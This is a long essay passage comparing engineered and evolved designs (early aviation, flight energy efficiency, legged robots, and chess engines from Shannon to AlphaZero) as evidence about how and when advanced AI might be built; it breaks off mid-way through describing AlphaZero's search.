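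The propeller took even less trial and error. The brothers hoped to borrow a theory from marine engineers, but found that the engineers still relied on rules of thumb after a century of using propellers on ships. They decided to treat a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral, argued about it for months, and then designed one entirely by calculation. It turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Langley or the inventor Hiram Maxim managed.

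The invention of the aeroplane therefore supports the claim about search, at least for flight. The Wrights needed three gliders, some 50 wing shapes and a theory, whereas evolution had needed an immense number of animals. But the Wrights began with a curved wing, which Lilienthal had taken from birds, so they used one result of evolution's search without having to repeat it.

### What birds could not teach

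Birds probably also helped the Wrights solve the problem of balance, by giving them the idea of twisting the wings. In a 1900 letter to the engineer Octave Chanute, which appears on the page *Afflicted with the Belief*, Wilbur reported that buzzards seemed to recover from a gust by twisting the tips of their wings. If a bird turns the rear edge of one tip up and the other down, the air strikes the two wings at different angles and rolls the bird over like "an animated windmill". The brothers needed a way to do the same with a stiff frame of wood and wire. According to *The Wrights*, Wilbur found it when he absent-mindedly twisted a cardboard box for a bicycle tube and saw it as a pair of wings.

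In their later account, the brothers gave an engineering reason for twisting, or "warping", the wings and did not mention buzzards. Lilienthal had balanced by shifting his body, but a pilot can shift only a limited weight over a limited distance, while the force of a gust grows with the size of the wings. Warping uses the wind to restore balance, so the correcting force also grows with the size of the wings.

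Warping then caused a problem the brothers had not expected. The wing that met the air at the larger angle also had more drag, so it slowed, lost lift and sank, and the machine turned the wrong way. A fixed vertical tail made this worse. They cured it with a movable rudder that worked together with the warping, but did not fully overcome their difficulties in turns until September 1905, nearly two years after their first powered flight.

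Wilbur thought that watching birds had limits even as a way of learning to balance. In a 1901 talk, he said that a bird balances so well that its skill is invisible, and that "we only learn to appreciate it when we try to imitate it". He compared learning to fly to learning to ride a difficult horse. A person can study the horse from the fence, but most good riders have learned by getting on. Wilbur estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years.

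The inventors took from birds the curved wing, the idea of gliding without flapping and probably the twisting of the wing tips. They dropped flapping, feathers and muscle. They had to work out for themselves the pressures on a wing, the theory of the propeller and how to stop the aeroplane turning the wrong way, and they also had to develop the engine.

### Kokotajlo's argument from engines

In a 2021 post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Kokotajlo uses the history of the engine to criticise a family of arguments that advanced AI must be far off. He imagines a debate between Shorty, who expects it soon, and Longs, who does not. Shorty thinks the key variables are the size of a neural network and the length of its training. Once people can train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime, Shorty expects them to work out the remaining details within a few years.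 Longs objects that brains differ from artificial networks in many ways that nobody understands, and that people may have to repeat something like evolution's search.

Kokotajlo then moves the debate to the late 1800s. Shorty thinks the key variable is an engine's power-to-weight ratio, and expects flying machines soon after engines surpass birds' muscles. Longs replies that nobody knows how birds soar or steer, and that inventors may have to search as evolution did.

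Before he had any data, Kokotajlo guessed that this Shorty would have been right. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the Wrights' engine and found that its power-to-weight ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines. Their graph shows engines improving over time and matching bird muscle at about the time of the first flights. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not in which decade.

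He draws two lessons for AI. One, close to Moravec's, is that extra power reduces the need for ideas. With more power, more designs work, including crude ones, so people find a working one sooner. In the same way, a designer with a larger network and longer training should need fewer insights. He does not mean that enlarging a bad design makes it work; Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine 100 times as powerful.

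The complexity of the brain is also almost no evidence that AI is hard to build. Kokotajlo argues that even if a simple network ten times the size of the brain would be enough, human brains would look just as intricate, because the simple design would have put animals at a disadvantage. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and be very hard to give birth to. A much longer childhood would give an animal more time to learn but also more chances to be eaten, so built-in instincts are useful. Evolution tests millions of individuals anyway, so it can produce clever refinements with almost no extra resources. Much of the brain's complexity may also serve to keep an animal interested in reproducing, and add little to its abilities.

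Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be easy or hard. They also think the brain would certainly look complex if AI were hard, and would have a 95 per cent chance of looking complex if AI were easy. Seeing a complex brain should then lower their probability that AI is easy only from 50 per cent to 0.95/1.95, or about 49 per cent. A critic who thinks the brain's complexity is stronger evidence that AI is hard has to argue that the brain would probably look simpler if AI were easy, and Kokotajlo's reasons make that difficult.

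The Wrights' story supports his argument. In 1901 Wilbur was almost sure, but not certain, that rising air held soaring birds up. He and Orville made a powered flight two years later without having to settle the question.

Kokotajlo set a test for anyone whose argument rests on a property of the brain that AI lacks. They must show that the property is probably necessary for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly. They must also show that people will not work out how to provide it fairly soon after networks reach the required size and training time. He thought an argument about how much data AI needs might pass if its premises were true, though he doubted some of them.

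Several properties of birds would have failed this test in 1895. An aeroplane did not need to flap its wings or use energy as efficiently as a bird. Control was necessary, but the Wrights achieved it within a few years.

### Whether engines fixed the decade

Kokotajlo listed the gaps in his data. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many early engines. Most of the figures for steam engines came from whole locomotives, so they understate the engines' power relative to their weight, perhaps by half. The figure for bird muscle came from a single species, although Kokotajlo thought that doubling or halving it would change little.

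Figures from the inventors and from engine histories show a similar trend. Chanute, who introduced Wilbur's 1901 lecture, gave several of them. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Aerodrome* gives the power and weight of Langley's engine. *1903 Engine* gives the power and weight of the Wrights' engine, and *Note 28* gives the figure for a racing car.

| Engine | Pounds per horsepower | Source |
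|---|---|---|
| Locomotive, about 1886 | 200 | Chanute, introducing Wright |
| Marine steam engine, about 1886 | 60 | Chanute, introducing Wright |
| Lilienthal's steam engine, 1893 | 22 | Lilienthal |
| Light steam engines, 1901 | 10 | Chanute, introducing Wright |
| Light petrol engines, 1901 | 12.5 to 15 | Chanute, introducing Wright |
| Panhard racing car, 1902 | 10 | *Note 28* |
| The Wrights' engine, 1903 | 15 | *1903 Engine* |
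| Langley's engine, 1903 | 2.4 | National Museum of the U.S. Air Force |

These numbers support half of Kokotajlo's claim about the decade. The Wrights' first powered machine had a 12-horsepower engine and weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. In 1886, when engines weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, the engine alone would have weighed 720 pounds, so nobody could have flown a similar machine in the 1880s, however well they understood wings and balance.

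The Wrights' experience also supports his view that power can replace refinement. They had planned for eight horsepower, and when the engine gave more, they used the surplus to carry 150 pounds of extra strengthening. The engine was crude but good enough. They later realised that it had produced less than half the power an engine of its size should have.

But the table also shows that good engines were not enough. Langley flew an unpiloted steam-driven model for 3,300 feet in May 1896, as Smithsonian Magazine recounts, and then received a government grant of $51,000 to build a machine that could carry a person. This full-sized Aerodrome crashed into the Potomac River on 7 October 1903 and failed again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew. The lack of power that Moravec saw in Langley's steam-powered machines does not explain these failures, because the Aerodrome's petrol engine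 gave more than six times as much power for its weight as the Wrights' engine did.

Langley's supporters blamed the launching catapult for the crashes. *Note 28* attributes them to structural weakness and not to the engine, and a later trial fits that explanation. In 1914 the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss rebuilt the Aerodrome. According to *The Wright Smithsonian Controversy*, the old engine now gave only two-thirds of its original power, but Curtiss had replaced the flimsy hollow ribs with solid laminated wood, and the wings no longer bent as they had in 1903. He had also altered the propellers, so the trial did not test the structure alone. Even with a newer 80-horsepower engine, no pilot managed to turn the machine more than a few degrees, whereas the Wrights' 1904 aeroplane had flown four full circles on 18 horsepower.

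Langley's failure shows that more power may solve one problem and leave another unsolved, though it does not refute Kokotajlo, who never thought that power would make any particular design work. Kokotajlo made a similar mistake himself. To show how simple a design could be with engines 100 times as powerful, he described a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity, apparently to keep it stable. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity does not help. The Wrights had reported that inventors who hung the weight far below the wings got a machine that swung like a pendulum. With enough power, a better version of the craft might still be simple, but someone would have to work out how to control it.

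It is harder to say what would have happened without the Wrights. By their account, the field was in a poor state in 1900. Maxim had given up after spending $100,000, a machine built with French government money had failed, Lilienthal and his English follower Percy Pilcher were dead, and the public classed flying machines with perpetual motion. An engine good enough for flight was available by 1901, but most of the people who might have used it had stopped trying. However, a French aviator flew nearly 500 feet in August 1907 in a machine laid out much like Langley's. His flight was not fully independent of the Wrights, because Chanute had been spreading news of their gliders for years. Still, with so many people building cars, and engines improving so quickly, someone else would probably have flown by about 1910. Kokotajlo's claim that engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane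 was invented is therefore plausible, as long as it allows a delay of several years for someone to solve the problem of control.

Kokotajlo called this precedent weak evidence that AI will follow the same pattern. He wanted someone to collect other cases of people trying to build something with an obvious counterpart in nature, to see whether flight was typical. It may not be, judging by nuclear fusion. We know from the stars that fusion is possible, and physicists have long known that temperature and pressure are among the key variables, but they have spent far more than a few years working out the details of a power station.

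People also understood the key variable better for flight than they do for intelligence. Cayley could derive the need for a light engine from the forces on a wing, and by 1901 Wilbur Wright could estimate that six horsepower from a 100-pound engine would probably be enough. Bird muscle was a useful comparison, but nobody needed it to calculate how much power an aeroplane would take. Shorty has no such calculation for intelligence and has to use the size of the brain as the standard. Kokotajlo acknowledged that he had not explained why size and training time should be the key variables, or exactly what a key variable is.

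His test for objectors is fair, but it is easier to apply in hindsight. A sceptic in 1895 could have shown that control was necessary and pointed to Maxim's and Lilienthal's troubles as evidence that it was difficult. Nobody then could have known that two bicycle makers would largely solve it within a decade. Someone who names a property that AI lacks today is in much the same position, and so is anyone who expects engineers to supply it soon.

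## Engineered and natural designs measured against each other

The Wrights' first aeroplane flew much worse than a bird. Aeroplanes have improved enormously since then, but whether they now fly better than birds depends on the measure. A jet is faster than any bird but can't land on a branch, and people have no agreed way to weigh one ability against the other. Anyone who claims that a machine beats an organism has to choose a task, a measure of performance and which resources to count, and changing any of these choices can change which one comes out ahead.

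### How far a joule carries a kilogram

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compared flying machines with flying animals, hoping to learn how artificial minds might compare with evolved ones. The group's *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) uses two measures. The first is the distance flown per unit of energy, which favours small fliers. A monarch butterfly can travel at least 100 kilometres on a kilojoule, about the energy in a quarter of a raspberry, while a Boeing 747-400 covers two millimetres. The second multiplies this figure by the flier's mass, because the butterfly weighs 0.6 grams and the airliner can weigh nearly 400 tonnes. A flier that scores 1 kg·m/J moves one kilogram one metre for each joule it spends.

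To score the albatross, Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, needed its speed, its energy use and its weight. Biologists had measured an average ground speed of 12 metres per second. They had also estimated that an albatross in flight uses energy at 2.35 times its resting rate, which was about 1,833 kilojoules a day. The calculation is:

- Energy use: 2.35 × 1,833 kJ ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 0.050 kJ per second
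- Distance per unit of energy: 12 ÷ 0.050 = 240 metres per kilojoule, or 0.24 metres per joule
- Score: 0.24 × 5.9 kg ≈ 1.4 kg·m/J for the lightest adults, and 0.24 × 12.7 kg ≈ 3.0 kg·m/J for the heaviest

Fernandez did the same for the airliner in *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400* (2020). The plane burns 10.77 kilograms of fuel per kilometre, and each kilogram contains about 44 megajoules, so the plane uses 474 megajoules per kilometre. The range of scores reflects the difference between the plane's empty weight and its maximum take-off weight.

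Some of the other figures are much rougher. The upper estimate in AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) assumes that the butterfly soars 85 per cent of the time, as observers saw on a particularly good day, and takes its figure for the energy used in flapping from a different species. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Wright Flyer* (2020) bases its estimate for the 1903 aeroplane partly on a 1904 newspaper report of how much petrol the engine used.

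| Flier | Metres per kilojoule | kg·m/J |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 100,000 to 600,000 | 0.065 to 0.36 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 | 1.4 to 3.0 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.022 to 0.061 |
| Gossamer Albatross (pedal-powered) | 2 to 4.6 | 0.19 to 0.46 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model aeroplane) | 32 | 0.086 to 0.16 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 | 0.39 to 0.83 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (solar-powered) | 1,490 | 111.7 |

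In the comparison AI Impacts first published, the albatross was two to eight times as efficient as the best machine, the 747. *Flights of wonder*, a post announcing the result, summed it up as "Evolution mostly won." In 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr, and the best machine was then 50 times as efficient as the best animal.

### Energy from the wind and the sun

Simple physics helps explain both results. In *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying*, from the University of British Columbia (UBC), an airliner glides 20 metres forward for each metre of height it loses. To keep it level, the engines must make up for that lost height, which takes about 0.5 joules of work per kilogram for each metre flown. According to UBC's *Air Transport*, engines turn only about a third of their fuel's energy into work, so the airliner uses about 1.5 joules of fuel energy per kilogram per metre. That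 gives a score of 1/1.5, or about 0.67, well within AI Impacts' range for the 747.

For any flier that supplies all its own energy, the score is roughly

glide ratio × efficiency ÷ 9.8,

where the glide ratio is the distance it glides per metre of height lost, and 9.8 is the strength of gravity. Muscle turns roughly 30 per cent of its energy into work, according to Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024), in *Why animals can outrun robots*. To score between 1.4 and 3.0 in still air, an albatross would need a glide ratio between about 46 and 98, far better than the airliner's 20. The wind must be doing much of the work.

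An albatross can cover nearly 500 miles in a day with only an occasional flap (Chu, 2017, *Engineers identify key to albatross' marathon flight*). Maywar, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Differential impacts of wind and waves on albatross flight performance*, found that albatrosses in the North Pacific met higher swells than those in the Southern Ocean, which probably let them extract more wind energy from the waves. An albatross's measured flight performance therefore depends partly on the weather.

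AI Impacts did not count energy that fliers collect on the way, which helps the Zephyr even more. The aircraft runs entirely on sunlight and recharges its batteries to fly at night, according to Airbus' *High-altitude flight powered by the sun*. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) calculates the score by dividing a voyage of 56,000 kilometres by the energy in a single battery charge, about 37,600 kilojoules, and multiplying by the aircraft's 75 kilograms. If the collected energy were counted, even an aircraft with a perfect motor would need to glide more than a kilometre for each metre of height lost to reach that score.

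The voyage lasted about 1,500 hours, or 62 days. If the Zephyr used one full charge each night, its score falls to 111.7/62, or about 1.8, which is within the albatross's range. Counting the sunlight that drove its motors by day would lower the score further. Neither headline result is therefore a reliable measure of whether the engineered or the natural design is better. AI Impacts called the study weak evidence because it covers few fliers and none of them was designed or evolved purely to score well on these measures.

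The Wright Flyer's score is more useful for the argument about shortcuts, because the plane flew despite being at least 23 times less efficient than an albatross. This fits Kokotajlo's view that extra power can make up for a lack of refinement, so engineers can reproduce an ability long before they match nature's efficiency at it.

### Better parts and worse runners

Aircraft are much faster than birds and can carry much more. Jets reached about 600 miles per hour in the 1960s and Concorde later reached 1,350, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal (2025). An albatross averages about 27. A 747-400 can take off at more than twice its empty weight, which leaves over 200 tonnes for fuel, passengers and cargo. Non-stop ranges are closer. An older 747 can fly 12,400 kilometres, according to UBC, but a bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird, has flown about 13,500 kilometres without landing. Small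 aircraft do much worse. A monarch butterfly's yearly migration can cover 3,000 kilometres, and UAH's *Undulating flight saves Monarchs energy, says award-winning study with drone implications* quotes a researcher as saying that even state-of-the-art drones could not match it.

Animals are better than robots at turning sharply, coping with rough surroundings and recovering from damage. Burden and colleagues compared animals with legged robots and found that the animals had greater range, agility and robustness. The best measurements are of running, but the researchers think animals also outperform robots at flying and swimming. Some robots nearly match the speed of animals their own size on regular ground, but they fall further behind on rough or soft ground. Animals can heal and can survive broken bones, and many lizards shed their tails, and many insects their legs, to distract predators.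 A robot with a damaged leg loses most of its range and agility.

Comparing designs by a single number can be misleading. The robot Ranger walked 65 kilometres in 31 hours on one battery charge, and for its weight it used half as much energy per kilometre as a person. But it needed the smooth track its builders had designed it for, and a small rock could have made it fall.

Burden and colleagues divided runners into five systems (power, frame, actuation, sensing and control) and compared the parts that animals and robots use in each. Surprisingly, they found that worse components do not explain most of the gap between the two.

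| Measure | Natural part | Engineered part | Which leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful energy per kilogram of store | Fat | Battery | Fat, by about 50 times |
| Strength for its density | Bone | Carbon fibre | Carbon fibre, by about 10 times |
| Turning force per kilogram | Muscle | Motor without gears | Muscle, by 2 to 5 times |
| Power per kilogram | Muscle | Motor | Motor, by 10 times or more |
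| Delay in carrying signals | Nerve | Ethernet cable | Cable, by at least 1,000 times |
| Number of touch and stretch sensors | About 250,000 in a person | Far fewer in a robot | Animal |

Nature has a large lead in energy storage, which matters a great deal for range. It also leads in turning force, but suitable gears can close that gap in larger robots. Engineered parts match or beat natural ones in most comparisons.

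Burden and colleagues concluded that engineers do not yet know how to combine good parts into a good runner. They imagined a cyborg with the best of everything, including fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones and fast wiring, and doubted that roboticists could make it run as well as an animal. This is a guess, although they noted that researchers could test it in simulation. They doubted it partly because parts affect one another in ways that appear only after assembly, and there are too many combinations to try them all. CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals* (2024) quotes one of the team, Kaushik Jayaram, who found it "kind of upsetting" that engineers could reach Mars but not build robots significantly better than animals at moving through natural environments.

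These results support the claim about mechanism for individual parts, since a motor works differently from a muscle and delivers more power for its weight. They are less encouraging about generality, because if intelligence resembles running, a machine could have faster components than a brain and still lack the brain's flexibility because nobody had worked out how to organise those components.

The same study gives some support to the claim about search. Burden and colleagues estimated that animals have had between 1,000 and 10 million times as many generations as robots, and that perhaps a quintillion times as many insects have lived as robots. Given that head start, they thought robots had improved markedly faster. Engineers can test designs quickly and copy a good idea from one robot to another, whereas a useful mutation in a cockroach can't spread to cheetahs. But engineers have not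 yet built a robot with an animal's all-round ability, so nobody can say how much search that will take.

### Are aircraft general fliers?

A critic of the comparison with flight can accept all the records aircraft hold and still object that each aircraft does only a few things well. An airliner needs a runway. A helicopter can hover but cannot cross an ocean as fast as a jet. An eagle can take off from a cliff, soar, dive, seize a moving animal and land on a ledge, all with the same body. On this view, engineers have built many specialised fliers and no general one, so the history of flight gives no reason to expect them to build a general intelligence, and might even be a reason to expect a collection of programs that each do one job very well.

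The usual reply is that specialised machines transformed transport anyway. Aircraft let people cross oceans quickly and move heavy goods, even though they could never catch a rabbit. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine must match an animal's full range of abilities before it can matter. It would have satisfied Hayes and Ford, who wanted useful tools. But it doesn't answer the critic, because the economic importance of airliners is no evidence that anyone can build a general flier.

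A better reply is that birds are specialists too. An albatross soars superbly over the sea but cannot hover like a hummingbird. Generality comes in degrees for fliers, as it does for minds, and an eagle is a more general flier than an airliner without being fully general. Engineers also had little reason to build a mechanical eagle when customers wanted cheap flights, so the absence of one may reflect a lack of demand.

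That explanation works less well for running. Roboticists have spent decades trying to build legged machines that can cross difficult ground, where wheels are least useful, and in 2024 animals were still clearly ahead. The critic is therefore right that success on one measure is weak evidence of general ability. But the evidence shows only that general ability in movement has come later and with more difficulty than speed or strength, not that engineers cannot achieve it.

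### The examples people remember

The aeroplane is a famous example partly because engineers succeeded. People who want to show that machines can surpass nature think of jets, cranes and telescopes more readily than of walking robots or batteries. If engineers had won 16 contests with nature and lost 16, someone who remembered 12 of the wins but only four of the losses would think that engineers win three-quarters of the time. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by collecting only cases in which nature leads.

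The choice of examples has affected forecasts of AI. In a 2020 forecast for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra had to decide whether a machine would need more or less computing power than the brain to do the same work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she drew on examples of evolved and designed systems, along with comparisons between AI programs and animals, and assumed that a machine would need ten times as much computing power as the brain. The examples came from a document by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped with the forecast. Different examples could have justified a different multiplier or none at all.

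A fair test would start with a list of problems that both evolution and engineers have tried to solve, chosen without regard to which did better. *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (AI Impacts, 2019) gives such a list, made before AI Impacts published any of its flight results. It has 32 candidate problems, including hovering, jumping, pumping blood, detecting light, insulating against heat, sticking to surfaces and storing energy. For each one, AI Impacts planned to find the best natural and engineered solutions and measure how long engineers took to go from half of nature's performance to matching it, and then to doubling it. It also planned to examine how closely the first machines to match nature resembled nature's designs. The answers would bear directly on the claims about mechanism and search.

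The group does not appear to have carried out the plan. The 2019 page still describes the project as having no results, and in late 2026 the section for such comparisons on AI Impacts' website contained only the pages on flight. Burden and colleagues came closer to a fair test within a single task, because they compared all five systems and reported the results whether animals or robots did better. But they chose representative animals and robots informally, and found no principled way to average the results.

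Nobody seems to have completed a fair test across many problems. Researchers would need a neutral list of problems, and they would also have to fix their measures in advance, including whether to count energy from the wind and the sun. The choice of measure can change the winner even for flying, which is a single entry on AI Impacts' list. In the updated study, the Zephyr leads by a factor of 50 when mass is counted, and the monarch butterfly leads by a factor of about 200 when mass is ignored.

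## How chess engines surpassed people

People and machines play chess by the same rules, and Elo ratings give an agreed measure of who plays better, so comparing them avoids most of the problems of comparing an albatross with an airliner. Machines caught up with the best human players in 1997 and have since become much stronger. Soon after the 2018 world championship, Kasparov wrote that a smartphone app could be stronger than Deep Blue, the machine that had beaten him. The winning method disappointed many of the researchers who had worked on the problem, because it looked so little like human thought.

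### Shannon's two strategies

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, began by showing that a machine could not play perfectly. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that examined a million lines of play every second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, so it would have to stop its search early and estimate which side was winning.

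Shannon's example of an evaluation function added up the values of the pieces, subtracted half a point for each weak pawn and added a tenth of a point for each legal move available. Suppose White is a knight ahead, which counts for 3 points, but has two more weak pawns than Black and ten fewer legal moves. The score is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so White's advantage is worth about a pawn. Shannon called the smaller weights his own rough estimates.

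He then described two ways to search. A type A program examines every move to a fixed depth, while a type B program examines only promising moves and follows each line until the position is quiet enough to judge. Shannon thought type A would be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side would take more than 16 minutes per move, even at a million positions a second. The program might also stop searching after White captures a queen but before Black recaptures, and so score the position as an easy win for White.

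Shannon cited experiments in which the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud while choosing a move. In one, a master considered only 44 positions. A type B program would need a rule for deciding which moves to examine, and Shannon proposed giving priority to checks, captures and attacks.

Shannon preferred selective search, although some accounts describe him as the advocate of exhaustive search. But he wrote that he was not suggesting a strategy "in our own image", because computers are fast and accurate but poor at analysis and recognition. He thought they should therefore calculate much more than people do, with a little selection to help.

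### How to skip moves without missing anything

A selective program saves time by ignoring moves that look bad, but sometimes one of them is the best move. Alpha-beta pruning avoids this risk while speeding up minimax, the method engines use to work backwards through the tree of moves.

Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The evaluation function would score the nine resulting positions like this, with higher numbers better for White:

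| White's move | Scores after Black's replies | Score if Black replies well |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 4 | 3 |
| B | 2, 9, 7 | 2 |
| C | 6, 1, 8 | 1 |

Plain minimax scores all nine positions and chooses A. With alpha-beta pruning, the engine works through the same table from left to right and stops whenever it has seen enough:

1. It scores all three replies to A and learns that A guarantees White 3.
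2. It scores the first reply to B and gets 2. Black could choose that reply, so B cannot be worth more than 2, and the engine drops B without looking at the other replies.
3. It scores the first reply to C and gets 6, which settles nothing. The second reply gives 1, so the engine drops C as well.

The engine has scored six positions instead of nine and chosen the same move. If it had looked at Black's best reply to C first, it would have needed only five. But if it had taken White's moves in the order C, B, A, it would have had to score all nine. In a deeper tree, the engine tracks alpha, the score White can already guarantee, and beta, the score Black can already hold White to. It abandons a line as soon as alpha equals or exceeds beta.

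Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gives the saving when the engine always tries the best move first. If each position has *b* legal moves and the engine looks *d* moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, plain minimax scores *b*ᵈ positions. Alpha-beta scores only

*b*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *b*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding *d*/2 up and down. For the small tree above, that is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. With 35 legal moves and a depth of four, it is 2,449 positions instead of about 1.5 million. The number of positions therefore falls from about *b*ᵈ to about *b*^(*d*/2), and the engine can look up to twice as far ahead for the same work. This is possible because showing that a move is bad takes only one good reply, so the engine has to consider every option at only about half of the levels.

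Real engines cannot identify the best move in advance, but they can order moves well by trying captures first, along with moves that scored well in a shallower search. Alpha-beta still counts as full search because it gives the same result as examining every line to that depth.

### The attempts to play like a master

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon studied chess as part of a wider effort to understand intelligence. The Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning* says their 1958 program, NSS, combined search with rules of thumb from chess strategy to reduce the number of moves it explored. Their approach was close to Shannon's selective type B, and selective programs remained the most popular kind until the 1970s, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*.

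Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion, made the most famous attempt to have a computer imitate chess masters. He turned to computer chess after losing his title in 1963 and spent decades on a program called Pioneer. Reznitsky and Chudakoff wrote in 1990 that it tried to follow masters' techniques for scoring positions, ordering moves and deciding when to stop looking ahead. It grouped pieces into chains, each with a goal and paths towards it. Google Arts & Culture notes that weak Soviet computers made this selective search necessary.

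Pioneer never became a strong player. Botvinnik admitted in *Computers in chess* that it had not advanced since he finished writing the book. He blamed the difficulty of the problem, his mathematicians' disenchantment and, above all, a lack of computer time. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and chess player, was unconvinced by these explanations. He wrote in *Playing Computer Chess in the Human Style* that he knew of no published game by Pioneer, and that Botvinnik had turned down a machine 100 times faster and a free trip to enter the 1989 world computer championship.

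Berliner also gave a more general reason why such programs struggled. He argued that a program would need about 20 pages of code to judge one of Botvinnik's endgames correctly without search, whereas searching another 20 positions would probably settle it. Adding a single pawn would change the result, so the code would be of little use elsewhere, and chess contains many thousands of situations like this. Berliner was a sympathetic critic who had written human-style programs himself and was working on another. He thought plans were useful but that a program needed search to discover what could go wrong with them.

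### Why full search won

The rules that selective programs used to discard moves were not reliable enough. If a rule keeps the best move 98 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it keeps the best move 40 times in a row is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent. One mistake can lose a game. Masters also discard nearly all the possible moves, but they are much better at judging which ones matter, and nobody knew how to write that judgment into a program.

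Full search also needs less chess knowledge than one might expect. Human players have to learn to recognise the pattern of a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. A program that only counts pieces will avoid losing its queen to a fork if it looks far enough ahead, because it works out the consequences of each move.

Programmers discovered this by competing. Northwestern University's program Chess examined only selected moves until version 3.6, when its developers found the code almost impossible to maintain. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, they began a complete rewrite in 1973, and the new version examined every move. Marsland recounts that the team behind another program, Blitz, found that discarding moves often saved too little time to justify the risk, and switched to full search when it got a Cray supercomputer. In 1980 Belle, which had special chess hardware, tied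 for the world computer championship with Chaos, one of the last selective programs, and won the playoff convincingly. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of knowledge.

Experts did not know when, or whether, computers would surpass the best human players. At a panel in 1984, one panellist expected a computer to become the unassailable expert at chess within five years, two expected it around the end of the century, and Marsland answered "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known". In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted having told students only a year earlier that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players.

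### Deep Blue

IBM's engineers built Deep Blue around a chip that could generate moves, evaluate positions and run an alpha-beta search by itself. Their slides for the chip-design conference Hot Chips describe a supercomputer with 30 nodes of 16 chess chips each, 480 in total, and give an average speed of 200 million positions per second. *Deep Blue*, a 2002 paper by the designers Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, reports that the machine reached about 200 million in quiet positions but averaged 126 million in its longer searches during the 1997 match. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts the human player's speed at about two positions per second.

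At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes. With 35 legal moves at each turn, plain minimax could search only six moves ahead in that time, counting both sides' moves, while alpha-beta with perfect move ordering could search 12.

Deep Blue also contained a great deal of chess knowledge that people had built up over centuries, although its approach is often called brute force. Its evaluation function recognised more than 8,000 features of a position. According to the slides, the designers considered the chip's speed less important than including every evaluation term from the chess books and adding more to cover each known weakness of computer players. Grandmasters also helped prepare its openings.

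### Racing fruit flies

John McCarthy was unimpressed by how the field had reached this point. A Russian mathematician had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly from which geneticists learned a great deal because it is simple and breeds quickly. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) wrote that computer chess had developed much as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He had already complained in a 1989 draft that chess programming had become a sport and a business.

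McCarthy had a specific loss in mind. He listed three things that human players do and that programs would need for harder problems than chess:

- People select which moves to consider.
- They reject a move because it resembles one that failed in a similar position, whereas a program might reject the same move millions of times.
- They divide a position into parts, analyse each one and then consider how the parts interact.

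McCarthy illustrated the last of these by imagining chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but a program that treated the whole board as one problem could not search deeply.

McCarthy's complaint was partly about incentives. In the 1970s he told a manager at the defence research agency DARPA that a student's chess program had contributed to the recognition of complex patterns. The manager agreed but asked that the dissertation not acknowledge the agency's support. McCarthy suspected that big companies found chess easier to justify as publicity than as research. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computing power, so that programmers would have to find better ideas.

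Berliner held almost the opposite view of competition. He thought researchers who published a few chosen positions could adjust their programs until those examples worked, which he called "manicuring". In a tournament, a program had to play whole games, including the parts its author would rather have avoided. Both men had a good point. Competition quickly exposed ideas that did not work, but it rewarded only strength at chess, and Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess.

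### AlphaZero learns where to look

DeepMind's AlphaZero brought back Shannon's selective search, but it learned for itself which moves to examine. David Silver and colleagues described it in a 2018 paper, *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm that Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play*. The program started with the rules of chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and no examples of human play.

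AlphaZero used a neural network that took in a position and produced two things: a probability for each legal move, meaning how likely the move was to be worth playing, and an estimate of the final result. A search then used both. At each position in the tree, it followed the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *Q* is the average result found so far after that move, *P* is the network's probability for it, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the number of times the search has visited the position, and *c* controls how adventurous the search is.

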